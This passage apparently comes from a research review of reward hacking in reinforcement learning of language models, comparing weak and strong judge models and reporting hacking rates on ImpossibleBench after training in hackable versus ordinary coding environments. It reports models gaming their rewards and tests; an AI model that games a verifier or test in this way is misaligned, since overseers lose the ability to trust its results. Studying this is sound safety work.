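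*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence on verifier quality. It compared training with a weak judge model, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less, peaking at step 200 and then falling. With the strong judge, the panel's score kept improving to the end. More training was harmful only with the weak judge, so verifier quality interacted with the amount of training. The comparison did not include episode length.

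Khursheed and colleagues also tried RL on ordinary coding tasks without deliberate loopholes. Afterwards, their two character-trained models hacked 0.5% and 6.4% of the time on the LiveCodeBench tasks in ImpossibleBench, compared with 52% and 13% after RL in the hackable environments. The training tasks also differed, so the loopholes may not explain the entire gap.

There is less evidence on episode length. EleutherAI's RL runs included both single-attempt episodes and episodes with several turns of feedback, but neither produced enough hacking to show whether longer training episodes make it worse.
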